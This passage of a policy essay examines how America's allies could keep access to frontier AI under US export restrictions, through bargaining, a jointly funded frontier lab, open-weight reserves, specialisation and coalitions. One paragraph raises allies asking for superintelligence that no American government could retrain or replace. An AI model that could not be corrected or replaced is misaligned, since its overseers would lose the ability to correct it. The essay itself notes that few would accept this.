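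Canada's experience suggests how Washington might react. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit 49,000 Chinese electric cars at a tariff of 6.1 per cent. *The Rise of Middle Power Realism* (Dubach 2026) presents the deal as a success for diversification. Within about a week, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. In AI, suspicion of ties to China may be enough to provoke a reaction. Leicht's interviewer cited a report in Wired that the June order came partly from American claims that SK Telecom, a South Korean company with access to Mythos, had such ties. If so, an ally that openly prepared to supply China with chipmaking machines could lose its access before it had bargained for anything.

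A smaller threat could work better. Suppose Washington would lose 10 units by giving an ally what it wants. Washington should give way if *pL* is greater than 10, where *p* is the chance that the ally will carry out its threat and *L* is Washington's loss if it does.

| Threat | Loss to Washington, *L* | Chance, *p* | Expected loss, *pL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell advanced chipmaking machines to China | 100 | 5% | 5 |
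| Refuse to copy the next American export control | 20 | 70% | 14 |

The numbers are invented, but the Greenland dispute fits the pattern. According to the Hindustan Times article, Trump dropped his demand to own the island because of how financial markets reacted and because Europe was ready to answer with trade measures. Those measures would have hurt Europe too, but it could plausibly have tolerated the harm.

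Forethought also worries that a superintelligent America might stop needing allies. Allies could ask for "kill switches", meaning a way to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promises. They could also ask America to build superintelligence that would refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. But as Forethought notes, this would bind America only if no American government could ever retrain or replace the system. Few Americans would accept that. For now, allies could more realistically ask to see the written rules for how AI used by the American government must behave.

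### Building a shared frontier model

Allies will need someone else's frontier model unless they build their own. Leicht has worked out how they could do so, although he doesn't yet recommend it. Under his plan, governments would fund a company that would be run like an American AI laboratory and hire leading researchers at market salaries. They would pay in all the money on the first day, with no right to withdraw it, so that none could leave under American pressure. Each government would appoint one well-informed person to deal with the company, and ministries would otherwise leave it alone.

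Leicht guesses that the project would cost $500 billion over four years. His ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The annual cost of $125 billion is less than half a per cent of their combined output and less than a fifth of what five American companies may spend in 2026. He thinks starting six months later would add at least $100 billion.

Funding the project may be easier than securing partners and American technology. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first, because each still hopes for good treatment from Washington on its own. The project would then lack Japan's chipmaking materials and South Korea's memory chips as leverage, which it would need to secure about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the American coding agents that already do much of the work in frontier laboratories. Washington could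 block both sales, or retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence.

In Leicht's proposed bargain, the members would keep supplying chipmaking equipment exclusively to America and its partners, and receive some of the finished chips in return. He adds that Washington might not take the project seriously until the project had its chips. That could happen, given Europe's record, but it would be risky for a government to stake $100 billion on it.

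A cheaper idea is to follow a few months behind the frontier and release open-weight models. Leicht objects that a developer working independently would spend almost as much as the leaders and have little to sell, while one that copied the leaders would need continued access to their models. These are good objections to a commercial competitor, but they matter less for an emergency reserve, since a model a year behind could still process tax returns. EuroStack accepts a shared open-weight model as such a reserve.

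Leicht says he would favour the full project if governments really wanted to pay for it and Washington either blocked the exchange of data centres for access or restricted chips even to allied data centres.

### Open-weight models on domestic machines

A government can prepare a backup AI model now by choosing an open-weight model, testing it for security, adapting it to its own documents and running it on machines in its own country. Officials would then practise switching to it. Nobody in Washington or Beijing could withdraw the copy. An American order might stop deliveries of new chips, but it would not remove those already installed.

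This need not be expensive. Suppose one server with eight top chips can answer 200 officials at once. To serve 10,000 officials at once, a government would need 50 servers, or 400 chips. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the hardware would cost $20 million. Agents that work for hours on their own would need far more chips.

Replacing rented American capacity across a whole economy would be harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) notes that domestic computing power is harder for foreigners to restrict, but is likely to cost more and leaves less money for putting AI to use. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing power for the whole country.

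Europe has announced larger sums. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, about three quarters of which it hoped would come from private investors. The EU's €30 billion programme for very large data centres grew out of this plan. The Commission proposed up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. All five would together have a sixth of the chips that Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany that the EU helped to pay for, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In the same month ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the French developer. This is not enough to put Europe at the frontier, but it is many times what a reserve for governments would require.

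Smaller agreements could help spread the cost. In November Britain and Norway said they would explore hosting public computing work securely and sharing methods for testing AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement includes no funding figure.

The reserve would fail if open-weight models fell far behind or if developers stopped releasing them. It would also be weakest in cyber defence.

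### Becoming hard to replace

A country can also concentrate its money on one part of the AI supply chain until others cannot easily do without it. Chatham House calls this specialisation. Vietnam, which is not an American ally, is a modest example. It wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years, according to the Bennett School.

The Bennett School also describes Britain's Sovereign AI unit, which invests public money in companies much as a venture-capital firm does. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design drugs. But Google's parent company created Isomorphic, so Britain may get the jobs and the research without gaining much bargaining power.

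Specialisation takes a long time. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors decades before its factories became indispensable, and a country that starts now might succeed only after AI has advanced too far for its specialty to matter. It might also choose the wrong niche, or the leader might pay to build a replacement, as America is doing with chip factories in Arizona.

Europe already has positions of this kind. The Institut Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that European governments could use them to deter economic pressure from both America and China, if they also offered to cooperate on new markets. But a company loses sales when its product is withheld, so the Dutch government would have to decide how much of ASML's business to risk for access to models that German or Polish companies would also use.

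### Carney's coalitions and limits on AI

In his Davos speech of January 2026, Mark Carney urged middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems. One such coalition could press for limits on AI that no ally could obtain alone. Its members would first agree on common tests and on reporting accidents. They could later require the tests before a model is sold in their markets, which together are too large for American companies to ignore.

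The coalitions have grown quickly on paper. In September Finland and Norway led a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty countries and the EU joined it, including Canada and Australia, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain did not, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the United Nations to work for a global agreement. Leaders from 31 countries joined a later online meeting and left it to experts to study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

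On 9 November, Canada, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration in Paris with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to give early warning of serious cyber incidents and of failures to control AI, and to create a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes the Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who agrees with the text but expects it to fail without regulators to enforce it.

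Three weeks later, Canada disclosed that intruders apparently using AI tools had stolen information from its government, including the defence and foreign ministries. Carney called for international coordination and said he had raised the problem with Trump, Burnham and France's president, Emmanuel Macron. According to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026), he acknowledged that Washington took a different view and said the next six months would show whether the leading AI powers could agree on safety measures. Britain plans to make AI safety a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

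Carney's government published its "AI for All" strategy in June and promised C$1.6 billion for Cohere, a Canadian AI company. It has also formed an AI alliance with Germany, which its AI minister promoted at a conference in September (Hogg 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). Some successes that people credit to the Davos programme came before the Davos speech. Canada agreed its entry to the EU's €150 billion defence fund in December 2025, and the electric-car deal with China came days before the speech.

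By October, the Hindustan Times article described the response to Carney's call as "distinctly patchy". Some Europeans complained that Canada could risk defying Washington because it did not have Russia next door. Taipei Times (2026) noted that most American allies kept quiet when Trump put 50 per cent tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president. Michael Manulak, a Canadian scholar quoted in HeadTopics' *Carney's Ad Hoc Coalitions Raise Concerns Over Sidelining UN*, expects many of the coalitions to be vulnerable when governments change. A Canadian official replied in the same article that the situation was too urgent to wait for slower institutions.

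So far the programme has produced declarations, meetings and some Canadian spending, but no limit on any AI company and no guarantee of access to any model.

### Which strategies suit which future

Winter-Levy and his co-authors combine the speed of AI progress with the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives, to get four scenarios called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so Washington has the means and the motive to restrict access to its best models. The table applies the two variables to the strategies above. Its judgements are rough and are not Carnegie's.

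| Progress | Gap | Holds up best | Holds up worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoints, backed by access deals | Open-weight reserve, which soon falls behind |
| Slow | Large | Access deals; a shared model has time to catch up | Waiting for alternatives to improve |
| Fast | Small | Domestic computing power and quick adoption | A shared model, which may be out of date when finished |
| Slow | Small | Adoption and specialisation | Large concessions in return for access |

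Carnegie's article concludes that a chokepoint is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those that most threaten middle powers. That seems right, because a country that makes something essential can sell it in good times and withhold it in bad ones. But few allies have a chokepoint, and the rest can't acquire one quickly.

Every allied democracy can adopt frontier AI. Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete with anyone at fitting it into their governments and economies. An ally that adopts quickly gets most of the benefits without owning a frontier company if the gap stays small, but it depends more on Washington each year if the gap grows. Adoption is therefore much safer if the ally keeps open-weight models in reserve, which costs little even if it never needs them.

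Allies without a chokepoint have the most to gain from acting together. Brookings argues that middle powers can collectively keep meaningful control over their technology. The Netherlands has ASML, Norway has cheap electricity and Britain has experienced AI testers. Estonia has none of these, but it could share in a deal the others made.

Allied democracies will find it difficult to bargain as a group because Washington can offer each of them something separately. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* observes that America has more leverage over single countries than over a united group. A government that already has early access to American models would be risking that access to help governments that don't have it. The group therefore needs to agree in advance that no member will accept a private exemption, but neither Britain nor Japan seems likely to sign such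 an agreement today.

### A second cut-off in 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 Washington again bars foreigners from the strongest American models, but this time lets American customers keep their access and leaves the order in force for a year. In one allied country, the benefits office, a team that defends the power grid and a drug company have been using the models.

| Strategy | First week | First year |
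|---|---|---|
| Joining industry to American AI | Linked factories lose the model | American partners may win an exemption |
| Data centres for access | The company has to obey the order | It lobbies for the host, which may also use some of the chips if the contract allows |
| Turning to China | Little beyond models anyone can download | Perhaps better Chinese models, with American retaliation |
| Shared frontier model | Nothing, since it would not exist yet | Still unfinished, and perhaps short of chips |
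| Open-weight reserve | Office work continues, if officials have practised | Work continues with an ageing model |
| Specialisation | Nothing | Delayed machines or parts begin to hurt American industry |
| Coalition | A joint protest and shared warnings of attacks | Joint bargaining, unless members accept separate exemptions |

In the first week, only the open-weight reserve helps much. The benefits office switches to it and pays people on time. Without a reserve, the office might be able to use older American models, as customers could in June 2026, but only if Washington again left them unrestricted. The drug company can continue its laboratory tests while it looks for a substitute. The grid team is in the most trouble, because attackers may use better models than its own. It would need warnings from other allies and enough engineers to disconnect vulnerable equipment.

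A country that hosts American data centres could take the more drastic step of cutting off their electricity that week. This would immediately hurt American companies, including those lobbying on the country's behalf, and companies would probably not build there again. The country would do better to threaten this only in a long dispute, if at all.

Over the year, the reserve matters less and bargaining matters more. The drug company's American competitors are using better models, so it may move its research to Boston. Delays in shipping chipmaking machines and their spare parts take months to affect American data centres, and Washington might respond with tariffs or less military help. A Dutch government could probably hold out longer than an Estonian or Taiwanese one, because it has more to withhold and no hostile neighbour.

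The reserve would still help at that stage. If an ally's offices can run for a year without American models, Washington has less reason to expect it to give in quickly, and the ally's threat to delay a shipment of machines is more credible.
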